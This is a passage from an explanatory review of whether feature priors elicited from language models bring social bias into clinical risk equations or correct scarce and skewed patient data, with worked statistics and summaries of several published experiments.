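Gandhi and Balas warn that the forced choice probably inflates these effects, because the model had no option to declare a tie. The results are also weak evidence about the medical associations the model has learned. A preference for giving Black patients a scarce appointment does not show whether the model associates being Black with a higher risk of kidney injury.

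### What has changed since the first audits

In 2023, Omiye and colleagues tested four commercial language models. Wang and colleagues report that all four repeated debunked claims about race, including supposed differences in lung capacity and pain thresholds. In 2024, Zack and colleagues found subtler distortions in GPT-4. According to Liu and colleagues, GPT-4 invented more male than female patients with diseases that affect both sexes about equally, such as COVID-19, and overstated the link between hepatitis B and Asian patients.

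Some newer models make fewer racial distinctions. In a pilot study by Chan and Kwek, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini attributed higher cardiovascular risk to Black patients in most clinical settings. Wang and colleagues built on that study and found that OpenAI's later GPT-5.3 Instant rated a Black child and a White child equal on all six obesity topics when both had the same risk factor. The comparison is rough because the two studies concerned different diseases.

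DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Thinking were less cautious, and never answered "equal" in any comparison where the children shared a risk factor. Caution also does not prove better knowledge. Wang and colleagues point out that GPT-5.3 Instant may have learned to avoid distinctions by race regardless of the evidence. Priors from such a model would leave out real differences in risk as well as false ones.

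Developers have since released newer models than any in these audits. Results vary so much between models of similar age that an old audit is a poor guide to the direction of a new model's skew, let alone its size.

### From beliefs to feature scores

None of these audits involved feature scores. The direct evidence comes from the breast cancer experiment by Choi and colleagues and the heart disease priors that Riegler and colleagues collected. Neither team was looking for bias, and the language models' answers about age and sex were reasonable. The more confident heart disease priors understated the difference between men and women, rather than exaggerating it as a stereotype might.

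There is some reason to expect worse bias from scoring prompts, because they usually require a number for every feature, and models behave differently when they cannot decline to answer. In Tsintsiper and colleagues' sex-guessing experiment, GPT-4o mini chose "female" in 70% of its answers when it had to pick a sex, but abstained every time when it was allowed to. However, a model can still give a neutral answer to a scoring prompt by giving race the lowest importance score or centring its coefficient prior on zero.

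Missing clinical information may also increase bias. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Fair and Reliable Organ Allocation* (2025) describes a test in which language models chose who should receive a donated kidney. When the models saw all the information about the candidates, the proportions of men and women they chose were closer to those on the waiting list. Without the information on medical viability, GPT and Claude chose disproportionately many women and Gemini disproportionately many men. A feature-scoring prompt contains no patient information, so the model can rely only on general associations. However, feature scoring does not require the model to favour one person over another.

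Asking a language model for a number does not by itself prevent bias. The GPT-5 model in the allocation audit also gave each patient a priority score from 0 to 100, and the patient it chose had the higher score in 95% of comparisons. Being Black rather than White added about 13 points. These scores rated patients rather than features, but they show that a skewed preference can persist when a model answers in numbers.

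### From scores to coefficients

The claim that scores change coefficients is the most certain of the four, because the formulas guarantee it whenever patient data are scarce. Prejudice can also enter the equation through a proxy. The chatbots in the obesity audit were most consistent about income, picking the low-income child in 40 of 42 comparisons. Hospital records seldom contain income but often contain insurance status. If a language model gave insurance status a large coefficient, the equation would affect racial groups differently wherever their insurance coverage differed, even if it left out race.

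### From coefficients to harm

Whether a changed coefficient harms anyone depends on its direction and on what the hospital does with the prediction. At the invented kidney hospital, Black and White patients had the same rate of injury. Suppose that race is the only feature and that a language model is confident, with a prior width of 0.2, that being Black either halves or doubles the odds:

| Proposed effect of being Black | Predicted risk, Black patients | Predicted risk, White patients | Predicted injuries in total |
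|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the odds | 13% | 22% | 20 |
| No prior | 20% | 20% | 20 |
| Doubles the odds | 29% | 18% | 20 |

If the hospital gave extra monitoring to everyone with a predicted risk above 15%, no Black patient would receive it under the prior that halves the odds. Under the prior that doubles the odds, surgeons who refused to operate on anyone above 25% would turn away every Black patient. The predicted total equals the real total of 20 injuries in all three rows, so checking only the total would not reveal either error.

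There is almost no evidence on whether these priors bring social bias into predictions in practice. A search of preprints found no study that fitted one clinical equation to several demographic groups, with and without a language model's feature prior, and compared the errors by group, though medical journals may contain one. The closest clinical result is from Skinner and colleagues, who compared patient groups but fitted a separate equation for each.

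### Warnings from the developers

The researchers who developed these methods warned about some of the risks of social bias, but their main results do not test those warnings because they measure overall performance and do not compare demographic groups.

Choi and colleagues included worked examples with explanations in their prompts, and cautioned that a user who chose such examples carelessly or maliciously could amplify a language model's biases. They also noted that judging the selected features by predictive accuracy could hide worse results for under-represented groups.

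Jeong and colleagues warned that biases from a language model's training text could lead to unequal performance across groups, and that this would be hard to fix. With ordinary feature selection, a developer can choose features separately for each group or add a fairness requirement to the training. Neither remedy has an obvious equivalent when the scores come from a commercial language model that the developer can only prompt. The researchers suggested combining the scores with methods based on patient data, or having a person review the scores.

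A more recent method, Statsformer, addresses unreliable priors in general. In *Learning When to Trust LLM Priors*, Zhang, Sagan and colleagues (2026) say that a language model's scores may be noisy, wrong or invented, and that users may not notice, but their main discussion does not mention social bias. Statsformer fits several prediction models with and without the scores, then weights them by how well they predict cases left out of the fitting. In theory, it should do about as well as the best weighted combination of those models, apart from statistical error. This guarantee covers only the average error over everyone, so the priors could still worsen predictions for a small group.

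### A test with homeless clients

The nearest published test comes from social services. Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou (2026), in *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction*, studied 471 homeless clients of a street outreach charity. Language models read each client's record and predicted one of four outcomes, from staying on the street to permanent supportive housing. In some runs, the prompt also named the most important feature, the client's best housing placement before 2019.

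The researchers chose that feature by training a random forest, a conventional prediction model made of many decision trees, on the charity's records and taking the feature it ranked highest. The experiment tests whether emphasising one feature changes how well a model works for different groups. It does not test whether language models' priors about features are biased, because the feature did not come from a language model.

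To measure disparity, Lee and colleagues calculated how often the model correctly identified people with each outcome, then how far each race or gender group's rate was from the overall rate. The table gives the results before and after they named the top feature, with the gaps in percentage points. Only the larger model was trained on the charity's records. Some prompts also included a summary of the outreach workers' notes.

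| Model and prompt | Accuracy | Average gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, no notes | 33.1% → 61.5% | 2.8 → 4.2 | 8.8 → 14.1 |
| Smaller model, with notes | 47.0% → 59.7% | 4.4 → 3.2 | 12.5 → 15.5 |
| Larger model, no notes | 70.2% → 69.7% | 7.1 → 4.2 | 20.9 → 15.7 |
| Larger model, with notes | 68.6% → 68.6% | 2.1 → 6.0 | 9.7 → 47.0 |

Naming the feature widened both gaps in two settings, narrowed both in a third and had a mixed effect in the fourth. Lee and colleagues suggest that earlier housing acts as a proxy for race or gender, because access to housing has long been unequal. That could explain why the gaps widened, but not why they narrowed for the larger model without notes.

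The last row is the most troubling because the largest gap grew almost fivefold while accuracy stayed exactly the same. A developer who checked only accuracy would have thought the change harmless. The size of the jump is uncertain, though, because the test set was 15% of the clients, about 70 people, and men outnumbered women by roughly four to one. The largest gap may therefore depend on a handful of clients in one group with one outcome.

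### Do biased answers about patients mean biased scores?

A defender of feature priors could accept every audit's findings and still deny that the priors bring social bias into predictions, because the audits mostly concern individual patients, while a feature prior describes a statistical relationship in a population. A model that sends poor patients to a psychiatrist too often might still correctly estimate how income relates to kidney injury.

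Some evidence supports this reply. *CLIMB* (Zhang, Hou and colleagues, 2024) measured two kinds of bias in the same language models. The researchers gave each model a diagnosis and calculated how likely it was to continue with names common in different ethnic groups, or among men or women. The models showed clear differences, even for diagnoses not particularly connected with either sex. The researchers then took the hospital records of 199 White men, changed the stated sex, ethnicity or insurance, and had the models diagnose the patients again. The resulting changes were small but consistent. The two measures have different scales, so the sizes are not strictly comparable, but a strong association inside a model evidently need not have an equally strong effect on its answers.

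The prompt can also affect bias. *Improving Fairness of Large Language Model–Based ICU Mortality Prediction via Case-Based Prompting* (2025) reports that a redesigned prompt made predictions of death in intensive care both fairer and more accurate without retraining. If a prompt can reduce bias in direct predictions, asking the model for established statistical evidence might also produce less biased scores. Capstick and colleagues also found that the priors elicited from language models differed from those the models seemed to use when making predictions.

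The reply works well against the audits of care, because choosing who gets an appointment or who should see a psychiatrist is too different from estimating a coefficient. It is much weaker against the obesity audit, where the researchers asked which of two otherwise equal children was at higher risk. That question is close to asking for the sign of a coefficient, and six of the seven chatbots usually chose the Black child.

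The reply also fails for Gouk and Gao's method, which derives its priors from cases that a language model has labelled. LoID is open to a similar objection because it relies on the probabilities of different wordings. The CLIMB researchers used such probabilities in much the same way and found associations that barely showed in the diagnoses.

Even a mild skew could do more harm in a prior than in a series of separate judgements. When Liu and colleagues changed the patients' demographic details in 19 diagnostic cases, the models ranked the correct diagnosis differently in 11 of them, but no group consistently had worse results. Errors like these can partly cancel across patients, but the same coefficient for race applies to every patient, so its error always shifts predictions in the same direction.

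Researchers could test the reply with a small experiment. They could ask several language models the question about two children, then ask the same models for a coefficient for race in an equation that predicts childhood obesity. If beliefs carry over into feature priors, Gemini 3 Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.2 should give coefficients that imply a higher risk for Black children, and GPT-5.3 Instant should give one near zero.

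## The case that these priors correct biased or scarce patient data

A prediction model built without a language model can still be biased, because patient records have faults. A hospital may have treated few patients from one group, or missed kidney injury in that group more often than in others. The argument for feature priors is that general medical knowledge can compensate for both faults, and that small groups benefit most because the prediction model has the least data about them.

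Scarce data is a simpler problem than biased data. At the invented kidney hospital, a chance difference of two injuries could have put Black patients' odds of injury 71% above or 56% below those of White patients. A race prior centred on zero with a width of 0.2 would have reduced this to 6% above or 5% below. Ordinary shrinkage also pulls the race coefficient towards zero, but it shrinks the coefficient for creatinine too, which has a real effect. Priors from a language model can be centred on a large coefficient for creatinine and on zero for race, so the equation keeps creatinine's effect while removing most of the chance difference between Black and White patients.

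Collecting data from more patients would eventually solve scarcity, but it would not correct skewed records. If doctors overlook half of all injuries in Black patients, 10,000 records only give a more precise estimate of the wrong coefficient. Langseth, Hellton and Hammer (2026) explain in *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* that better statistics alone can't solve this, because records from one population cannot show which of their patterns hold elsewhere. Cross-validation doesn't help, because it tests the equation on more patients from the same population. The correction has to come from outside the data, and a language model is a much cheaper source than a panel of specialists.

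### False links with age, sex and work

Vukadin and colleagues tested this idea with their method, LAAT, which pulls the proportions of an equation's coefficients towards a language model's scores. They removed certain people from the training portions of seven medical datasets, which created a false or exaggerated link with age, sex or employment. They left the test data unchanged.

They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance, in percent, that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen person with the outcome than to a randomly chosen person without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50, and a perfect ranking gives 100. The table compares plain logistic regression with LAAT, which uses scores from Gemini 2.0 Flash. The figures in brackets show the spread across repeated runs.

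| Outcome | People removed from the training data | Plain regression | LAAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes (large US survey) | Women with diabetes, men without it | 62.2 (0.4) | 79.0 (0.2) |
| Breast cancer recurrence | Under-50s whose cancer returned | 54.3 (6.6) | 71.1 (8.6) |
| Chronic heart failure | Women with a history of heart attack | 55.1 (8.2) | 66.2 (6.4) |
| Liver disease | Men with liver disease | 60.4 (6.7) | 71.4 (5.5) |
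| Contraceptive use | Working women who used none, non-working women who used some | 57.3 (3.0) | 66.6 (2.2) |
| Diabetes (768 people) | Under-50s with diabetes | 75.8 (3.3) | 78.4 (7.2) |
| Above-average body fat | Under-50s with above-average body fat | 84.5 (4.4) | 83.4 (18.0) |

The diabetes survey is the most extreme case. After the removals, every man in the training data had diabetes and no woman did, so sex alone predicted the outcome perfectly. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, scored 49.3, and TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on artificial tables, scored 50.1. Both methods are more flexible than plain regression but scored even lower. LAAT scored 79.0, although nothing in the training data could have shown that the link between sex and diabetes was false.

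Performance improved by 17 points on breast cancer recurrence and by 11 on liver disease. The gain on the smaller diabetes dataset was well within the spread between runs. On body fat, the average fell slightly, and the large spread suggests that some runs performed poorly. The language model's scores probably didn't cause this, because LAAT raised the body fat result from 81.1 to 91.0 with a small neural network instead of logistic regression.

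Most of LAAT's success on the diabetes survey seems to have come from the language model's scores alone. For logistic regression, the AUC depends only on the proportions between the coefficients, which LAAT pulls towards the scores. In a separate test, Vukadin and colleagues trained LAAT on a handful of undistorted survey records and reached 78.5, almost the same result. The experiment therefore shows that good scores can substitute for bad data. It is weaker evidence that combining a prior with a skewed dataset works better than using the prior alone.

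### Training on part of the population

Rezaeimanesh, Thind and colleagues (2026), in *What LLMs Know but Don't Say*, ran a similar test of LoID, the method that derives a prior from the probabilities of positive and negative wordings. They left people in certain categories or ranges out of the training data, then tested each equation on the whole population. The table gives the AUCs, rescaled to run from 0 to 100, for the six of their 15 datasets that concerned diseases.

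| Disease | Plain regression, skewed data | LoID, skewed data | Plain regression, representative data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head and neck cancer recurrence | 54.2 | 69.6 | 99.8 |
| Cervical cancer | 44.0 | 68.1 | 87.0 |
| Stroke | 60.8 | 69.4 | 84.2 |
| Chronic kidney disease | 82.2 | 90.1 | 99.3 |
| Diabetes | 88.3 | 90.6 | 96.3 |
| Heart failure | 74.6 | 75.3 | 84.9 |

The prior helped with every disease, but representative data helped far more. The records of 508 head and neck cancer patients are the most useful test of whether the language model used knowledge rather than memory, because they came from an unpublished dataset that no language model could have trained on. But a score of 99.8 is suspiciously high for predicting cancer recurrence, and one of the features may have revealed the outcome. The stroke and heart failure results are also slightly inflated, since Rezaeimanesh and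 colleagues used those datasets to choose LoID's settings.

In the same experiment, priors from AutoElicit, which asks a language model for the numbers directly, produced an AUC of 32.0 on chronic kidney disease, while plain regression on the same skewed data scored 82.2. An AUC below 50 means that the equation gave healthy people a higher risk than sick people more often than not. Kidney disease is well documented, so having medical knowledge in a language model's training text does not guarantee a useful prior, which also depends on how researchers extract that knowledge.

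### Moving to new hospitals and regions

In both of those experiments, the researchers decided which people to remove, but Langseth and colleagues used real divisions between populations. They trained a heart disease equation on 242 patients from Cleveland and tested it on 417 from Hungary and Switzerland. For diabetes, they trained on people aged 29 or under and tested on older people. For cancer death rates, they trained on 1,106 counties in the US South and tested on 1,664 counties elsewhere. They also used two non-medical datasets, on house prices and income.

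They asked six language models for coefficients, with and without a reasoning step, and repeated each request 50 times. They then shrank the equation's coefficients towards the average answer, using cross-validation on the training population to choose how much to shrink them.

The simplest version of this prior used the average answers but not their spread. On heart disease, it reduced log loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions, by 12% (95% interval 4% to 20%). The AUC hardly changed, so the prior made the predicted risks more accurate without improving the ranking of patients. On cancer deaths, it reduced squared error by 2.4% (interval 1.7% to 3.0%).

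To check whether the language models' knowledge was responsible, Langseth and colleagues corrupted the priors by attaching the numbers to the wrong features or reversing some of the signs, then tuned the strength again. The real prior clearly beat its corrupted versions in 20 of 24 comparisons. Some of the knowledge may have come from the researchers, though, because their prompts included hints, such as that glucose is the strongest single predictor of diabetes.

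Comparing gains between populations can help distinguish priors that correct bias from those that compensate for scarce data. A prior that corrects bias should help more in the new population than in the original one. On heart disease, the prior improved the AUC by 1.7% among held-out patients from the original population and by 1.0% in the new one. On diabetes, the gains were 3.7% and 1.0%. In these two cases, the prior mainly compensated for small samples. Only the cancer data showed a larger gain in the new population, with 0.1% in the South and 3.9% elsewhere. Those records describe counties, so they offer little evidence about predictions for individual patients.

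The choice of language model and prior also made a larger difference than the average benefit. Across 48 combinations, the change in error when predicting cancer deaths ranged from a 2.9% increase to a 6.1% reduction, and on every dataset at least one combination did worse than using no prior. Cross-validation avoided the worst combinations but could not identify the best.

### Small groups in the kidney study

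If priors mainly help with small samples, they should be most useful for small patient groups. The kidney-injury study by Skinner and colleagues comes closest to testing this. It used unpublished Baylor College of Medicine records of heart operations between 2017 and 2022. Each of the five groups had 163 to 265 patients and more than 1,000 features, including laboratory results, drugs and blood-pressure readings from up to 36 hours after surgery. The equations predicted how much creatinine would have risen by 60 hours.

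GPT-5.2 scored the features without seeing any patient data. The researchers compared three versions of spike-and-slab regression: one with no language model, one with an adaptive prior that could discount the scores, and one that used GPT-5.2's raw probability for each feature. The last column shows the spike-and-slab lasso, another conventional method that uses no language model. The figures are mean squared errors multiplied by 100, so lower is better.

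| Patient group | No prior | Adaptive prior | Raw probabilities | Spike-and-slab lasso, no prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 6.83 | 6.29 | 10.21 | 6.31 |
| Female smokers | 8.00 | 7.31 | 10.61 | 7.17 |
| Over 80 | 4.34 | 4.11 | 4.60 | 3.81 |
| Liver disease | 3.66 | 3.63 | 4.93 | 3.49 |
| Weakened immune system | 17.57 | 17.17 | 18.52 | 14.30 |

The adaptive prior reduced prediction errors most for female smokers and Black men, by 9% and 8%. Each reduction was about twice the largest standard error for that group. The raw probabilities made predictions worse in all five groups, and by far the most for Black men.

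The last column weakens the case because the spike-and-slab lasso, which uses no language model, matched the adaptive prior's result for Black men and beat it in the other four groups. A hospital that wants better predictions for small groups may gain as much from a better conventional method. With the lasso version, the adaptive prior added little when the researchers used all the data. Its advantage for patients over 80 was 0.02, but it rose to 0.16 when they trained on 100 patients, as expected if the priors help more when data are scarce.

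### Better on average or better for each group?

None of these experiments shows that a shared equation treats groups more equally. Vukadin and colleagues report one AUC per dataset, with no separate figures by sex or age. The diabetes survey still gives some indirect evidence. An equation that ranked nearly every man above nearly every woman could hardly have scored 79.0 on the unchanged test data, so LAAT must have removed much of the false link with sex. But the AUC measures only ranking, so the equation could still have understated women's risk and missed more cases in women than in men.

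The distortions were also unusually easy to detect because the test data did not contain them. A real hospital has no undistorted test set. If its doctors overlook injuries in Black patients, those injuries will be missing from both the training and test records. A prior that corrected the problem would then appear to make predictions worse, because the equation would predict injuries that nobody had recorded.

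The kidney study does report results by group, but it used a separate equation for each group. The equation for Black men had no coefficient for race or sex, since these were the same for every patient. The language model's knowledge of laboratory values could therefore improve predictions for these patients, while false assumptions about race or sex itself could not affect the predictions. A shared equation that included race would allow both effects, and predictions could get better or worse.

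Correcting a false link in patient data also requires accurate information about the true relationship, and language models do not always provide it. *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (2025) describes a test in which Llama-8B, a small model, received only a person's race, ethnicity or sex and no clinical information. Some of its answers about diabetes put women at lower risk than men, and others put men at lower risk. The model was judging risk directly rather than supplying feature priors, but a prior based on such inconsistent answers could not reliably correct a bias involving sex.

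### When the prior and the records share an error

The successful corrections all depend on the language model's priors not having the same skew as the patient data. The priors may share that skew, because language models learn partly from medical research, much of which uses hospital records with the same gaps. If doctors in many places overlook kidney injury in Black patients, published studies may report a low risk for them, and a language model's priors may reflect that low estimate.

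Suppose Black and White patients at the kidney hospital really have the same risk, but doctors recorded only two of the four injuries among Black patients. The table shows what happens when race is the only feature and the prior has a width of 0.2.

| Language model's proposal for Black patients | Fitted odds compared with White patients | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No prior | 56% lower | 91% lower to 112% higher |
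| Same odds | 5% lower | 35% lower to 39% higher |
| Half the odds | 50% lower | 66% lower to 27% lower |

The correct prior removes nearly all of the error. The prior that agrees with the faulty records leaves almost all of it and makes it look well established. Without a prior, the interval is so wide that a careful analyst would draw no conclusion about race, but with the agreeing prior, the interval excludes equal risk.

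The LAAT results hint at this problem. LAAT helped least on the smaller diabetes dataset and the body-fat dataset. In both, the removals exaggerated the effect of age, and medical texts also associate older age with diabetes and body fat. By contrast, LAAT helped considerably on the liver disease dataset, where the removals made the disease look more common in women, contrary to the usual medical picture. This pattern is far from conclusive, because plain regression had already performed fairly well despite the two age-related distortions, which left less to repair. LAAT also helped with chronic heart failure, where the removals strengthened a familiar association between men and heart attacks.

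Using the patient data to decide how far to trust the prior can make the problem worse. Zou and Liu tested a rule that accepts a language model's prior only if the prior is at least as close as zero is to a first estimate from the patient data. In the kidney example, the rule would accept the false proposal of half the odds, because it is close to the estimate from the faulty records. It would reject a proposal that Black patients had slightly higher odds, even if that were true. Zou and Liu acknowledge this weakness and advise against using such priors for coefficients that matter for fairness unless someone who knows the field has checked the language model's stated reasons.

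Cross-validation on biased data can miss the bias too. LAAT could correct the bias in the diabetes survey because the researchers had fixed its trust parameter at 100. If they had chosen the parameter by cross-validation on the skewed training data, an equation that relied on sex alone would have looked perfect, and the language model's scores could not have improved on it. Langseth and colleagues had a milder version of this problem with their income data, which included about 27,000 training records. Cross-validation reduced the prior's influence to almost nothing, and they could not tell whether the prior was useless in general or only in the population they had used for tuning.

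A second language model would not be much of a check either. Zou and Liu compared coefficients proposed by models from Anthropic and Google and found that the models' errors correlated at 0.89 to 0.99. Two models could therefore agree with each other and with the hospital's records because all three share the same error.

The house-price data used by Langseth and colleagues show that a better score can depend on a racial association. One column encoded the share of Black residents in each area, using a formula based on a hypothesis about segregation. With that column, the best prior reduced the error in the new population by 11.5%. After the researchers removed the column on ethical grounds, the reduction was 7.9%, so about a third of the prior's apparent benefit had depended on it.

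## How far patient data can override a wrong prior

Collecting more of a hospital's records will not correct a wrong prior if the records contain the same error. If the records are accurate and only the language model is wrong, data from enough patients will eventually outweigh the mistake, provided the prior is a bell curve. But a false belief about a small group takes many more patients to correct than a false belief about a laboratory value, and until it is corrected, the usual measures of accuracy may look better than they would without the prior.

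### The error that remains

Suppose the hospital predicts how far each patient's creatinine will rise after surgery, as Skinner and colleagues did. One standardised feature is uncorrelated with the others and has a true coefficient of β. The records of n patients alone would give an estimate b, which equals β on average and has a variance of σ²/n, where σ is the standard deviation of the variation in patients' outcomes that the features can't explain. The language model's prior for β is a bell curve with centre m and width τ.

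As before, the fitted coefficient is a weighted average of b and m:

fitted coefficient = (b · n/σ² + m · 1/τ²) / (n/σ² + 1/τ²)

Over many samples, b averages out to β. Putting β in place of b, and then subtracting β from the whole expression, leaves the statistical bias that the prior still causes:

remaining bias = δ / (1 + nτ²/σ²)

where δ = m − β is the prior's original error. The bias shrinks as patients accumulate, and it shrinks faster if the prior is wide.

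Suppose σ is 1, the feature truly has no effect, and the language model's prior is centered at 0.5 with a width τ of 0.2. With 25 patients, nτ²/σ² is 25 × 0.04 = 1, so half of the error remains, or 0.25. With 100 patients, a fifth remains, or 0.10.

A coefficient for race moves more slowly because a yes-or-no feature for a small group varies little. A standardised feature has a variance of 1. If 10% of patients belong to a group, its yes-or-no feature has a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the n in the formula becomes 0.09n. With 100 patients, 0.37 of the original 0.5 remains.

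| Patients | Laboratory value | Group with 10% of patients | Group with 2% of patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| 500 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

Halving the error takes 25 patients for the laboratory value, about 280 for the larger group and nearly 1,300 for the smaller one.

Real hospitals would often need more patients. A yes-or-no outcome carries less information than a measurement, so if one patient in five develops kidney injury, the hospital needs roughly six times as many patients to achieve the same correction. Correlated features can increase that number further, doubling it if insurance status and other features account for half of the variation in race.

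Small groups get less accurate predictions even without a language model. In a breast cancer example with 920 participants, Riley and colleagues expected an average error in predicted risk of 3.2 percentage points for premenopausal women, who made up 26% of the dataset, and 2.7 points for postmenopausal women. A confident prior makes predictions for a small group look more certain without adding any information about that group.

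### A lower average error that always points the same way

With 50 patients, a group that makes up 10% has five members. Without a prior, the estimate of the group's coefficient is right on average but has an expected squared error of 1/4.5, or 0.222. With the wrong prior, the estimate has a bias of 0.42. The squared bias is 0.180 and the remaining variance is 0.005, so the expected squared error is 0.185, and the estimate is more accurate by this usual measure than it was without a prior.

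But the prior shifts every hospital's estimate in the same direction, as in the earlier kidney example. Across hospitals with 50 patients, 95% of the estimates would fall between −0.92 and 0.92 without the prior, and between 0.28 and 0.56 with it. The equation's constant would offset part of the error, so predictions would be about 0.38 too high for members of the group and 0.04 too low for everyone else.

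Zou and Liu derive how long a wrong prior keeps this advantage over having no prior. It lowers the expected squared error as long as

n(δ² − 2τ²) ≤ σ²

In the example, δ² − 2τ² is 0.17, so the wrong prior loses its advantage after 5 patients for the laboratory value, 65 for the 10% group and 300 for the 2% group. A false belief about a smaller group looks like an improvement for longer. If the prior's error is less than about 1.4 times its width (0.28 here), using the prior is better than using none at every sample size, but it still biases every hospital's estimate in the same direction.

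An error in a coefficient that all patients share can also harm one group more than another. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) proves in general that this difference depends on how the features are distributed in each group, and that a small overall loss can hide a larger change in how errors are divided between groups. For example, an error of 0.1 in the creatinine coefficient adds 0.01 to the average squared error in a group whose creatinine has a standard deviation of 1, and 0.04 in a group where it is 2.

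Estimates are still biased without the language model. If the group's true coefficient were 0.5 and the hospital had 50 patients, a conventional prior of the same width centred on zero would hide 0.42 of that coefficient. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) similarly argues that merging small groups into larger ones to get stable predictions reduces the average error but replaces the minority's distinctive pattern with the majority's. According to *Alternatives to default shrinkage methods can improve prediction accuracy, calibration, and coverage*, shrinkage generally improves average accuracy but inevitably biases the coefficients, which can lead to poor calibration. A hospital therefore has to choose which bias to accept. A prior centred on zero at least biases the estimates towards treating the groups alike, and it does not depend on what a language model has learned.

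### Simulated scores of known quality

In these examples, the prior's width is fixed in advance. Several newer methods use the patient data to set how much weight the language model gets. This should protect patients better if the data show which scores are good and which are bad.

Skinner and colleagues tested this with simulated data, so they knew the right answer. They generated data for either 100 or 250 patients, with 1,000 correlated features, of which only 20 affected the outcome. They made up the importance scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, without using a language model, and controlled the scores' quality. At a quality of 1, every relevant feature scores 5 and every irrelevant feature scores 1. At 0.5, the scores are no better than random guesses. At 0.7, a score is 1.2 points away from the ideal on average.

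LLM-Lasso, the method that turns scores into lighter and heavier penalties, performed badly with mediocre scores. When score quality was 0.7 or lower, the error in its coefficients reached 1.64 times that of the plain lasso. Setting the trust parameter to zero would have given exactly the plain lasso, but cross-validation often failed to select zero.

Irrelevant features outnumber relevant ones 980 to 20, which helps explain the failure. At a quality of 0.7, the researchers' formula gives the top score to about 70 irrelevant features but only about 8 relevant ones. With 100 patients, LLM-Lasso included 36% of the irrelevant features that had the top score. It never included a relevant feature that had the lowest score.

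Skinner and colleagues' adaptive prior, which can learn to ignore the scores, was much safer. With random scores, its coefficient error was within 0.1 of the error without scores, which was about 30 for spike-and-slab in the harder setting. With scores of quality 0.9, the error fell to about a quarter of that. So in this test, the data overrode bad scores, while good scores still reduced the error.

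Real scores gave a similar but less uniform result. For the kidney patients over 80, the researchers collected 25 sets of scores from GPT-5.2, using five prompts. The adaptive prior improved spike-and-slab regression with 24 of the 25 sets. With the spike-and-slab lasso, two of the prompts consistently led to better predictions than using no prior, and two led to worse predictions.

### Scores mixed with noise

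LAAT, which pulls the proportions of the coefficients towards the scores, can't learn to distrust them, because its trust parameter stays at 100 whatever the data show. Vukadin and colleagues therefore tested how much damage bad scores would do. They took scores from GPT-4o mini and mixed them with random whole numbers between −10 and 10:

noisy score = (1 − ε) · score + ε · random number

At a noise ratio ε of 0.6, the random numbers outweigh the language model's answers. LAAT still outperformed the same prediction models without scores, on average over ten datasets, seven of them medical. The comparison was lenient because the training sets contained only one, five or ten examples of each outcome, too few for a regression to learn much.

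The mixture also keeps part of the original signal. The random numbers average zero, so at a ratio of 0.6 the expected score for each feature is 40% of the original, with the same sign. LAAT uses only the proportions between scores, so shrinking them all to 40% has no effect by itself. The test therefore adds random scatter to the scores but, on average, keeps their original signs and proportions.

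### Checking scores against held-out cases

Statsformer tests the scores more thoroughly than LLM-Lasso does. Zhang and colleagues built it from four kinds of prediction model: the lasso, random forests, XGBoost and a kernel support vector machine, which classifies cases by their similarity to training examples. They trained several versions of each kind that rely on the scores to different degrees, including not at all. Statsformer weights each version by how well it predicts held-out cases, so a version that relies on bad scores should get little weight.

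Statsformer with scores from OpenAI's o3 did better than the same combination of models without scores in most comparisons on eight datasets. Three of the datasets were medical and contained gene measurements from cancer patients. The error rate fell by 26% for a form of leukaemia, where the data covered only 189 patients, and by 4% to 5% for breast and lung cancer. On the other five datasets, which included bank marketing and internet advertisements, the improvement ranged from zero to about 4%.

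To test the safeguard, Zhang and colleagues inverted the scores so that the least important features ranked highest. Performance returned to about what it was without scores, and neither version was clearly better across the datasets.

The theoretical guarantee is looser than this result suggests. It allows for a statistical error that shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many patients. The level of trust must also be estimated from limited data. Riley and colleagues found the same weakness in ordinary shrinkage, where the right amount of shrinkage was hard to estimate and the resulting clinical models were unreliable, especially when the sample was small.

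### Why errors against one group are harder to catch

All three tests corrupted the scores in ways unrelated to any group of patients. Skinner et al. and Vukadin et al. used random errors, and Zhang et al. made every score wrong at once. A socially biased prior would probably have mostly sensible scores and a few errors that all disadvantage the same people. Such a prior is harder to correct.

Random errors partly cancel, but errors in the same direction add up. Suppose five features, such as living in certain postcodes or having a certain kind of insurance, are more common among Black patients than among others, and the coefficient for each is wrong by 0.2. If the signs of the errors are random, the total error for a patient with all five features is typically about 0.45, and it is as likely to be too high as too low. If every error raises the predicted risk, the total is 1.0 for every such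 patient. A test that averages over many random corruptions, as Skinner and colleagues did with 500 simulations per setting, measures the milder case, where the errors partly cancel.

Errors about a small group also barely affect overall accuracy. For the group that makes up 10% of patients, a coefficient that is 0.42 too high adds only 0.016 to the average squared prediction error, while unavoidable noise contributes 1. By a rough calculation, the hospital would need about 1,000 held-out patients before the difference in accuracy between this equation and one with the correct coefficient exceeded two standard errors. With 50 or 100 patients, any method that judges the scores by average accuracy can hardly detect the error.

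Inverted scores, by contrast, worsen predictions for all patients, so even a modest number of held-out cases can be enough to detect them. Statsformer's success against inverted scores is therefore good evidence that it can reject a useless prior, but weak evidence that it would reject a useful prior that includes a false belief about race.

### Asking again, or asking another model

If a language model's errors were random, a researcher could reduce them by averaging many answers to the same question. Zou and Liu tested this on six prediction problems. They obtained coefficients from Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for all six and from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 for five. Only two of the problems, on diabetes and breast cancer, were medical. Three concerned house prices, and one was artificial, with randomly drawn coefficients.

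The errors correlated at 0.92 to 0.99 on average across repeated answers and reworded prompts, about as closely as the errors of the two companies' models did with each other. Averaging the answers therefore barely reduces the error. If the errors of any two answers correlate at 0.95, averaging 20 answers reduces the typical error by about 2%, compared with 78% if the errors were independent.

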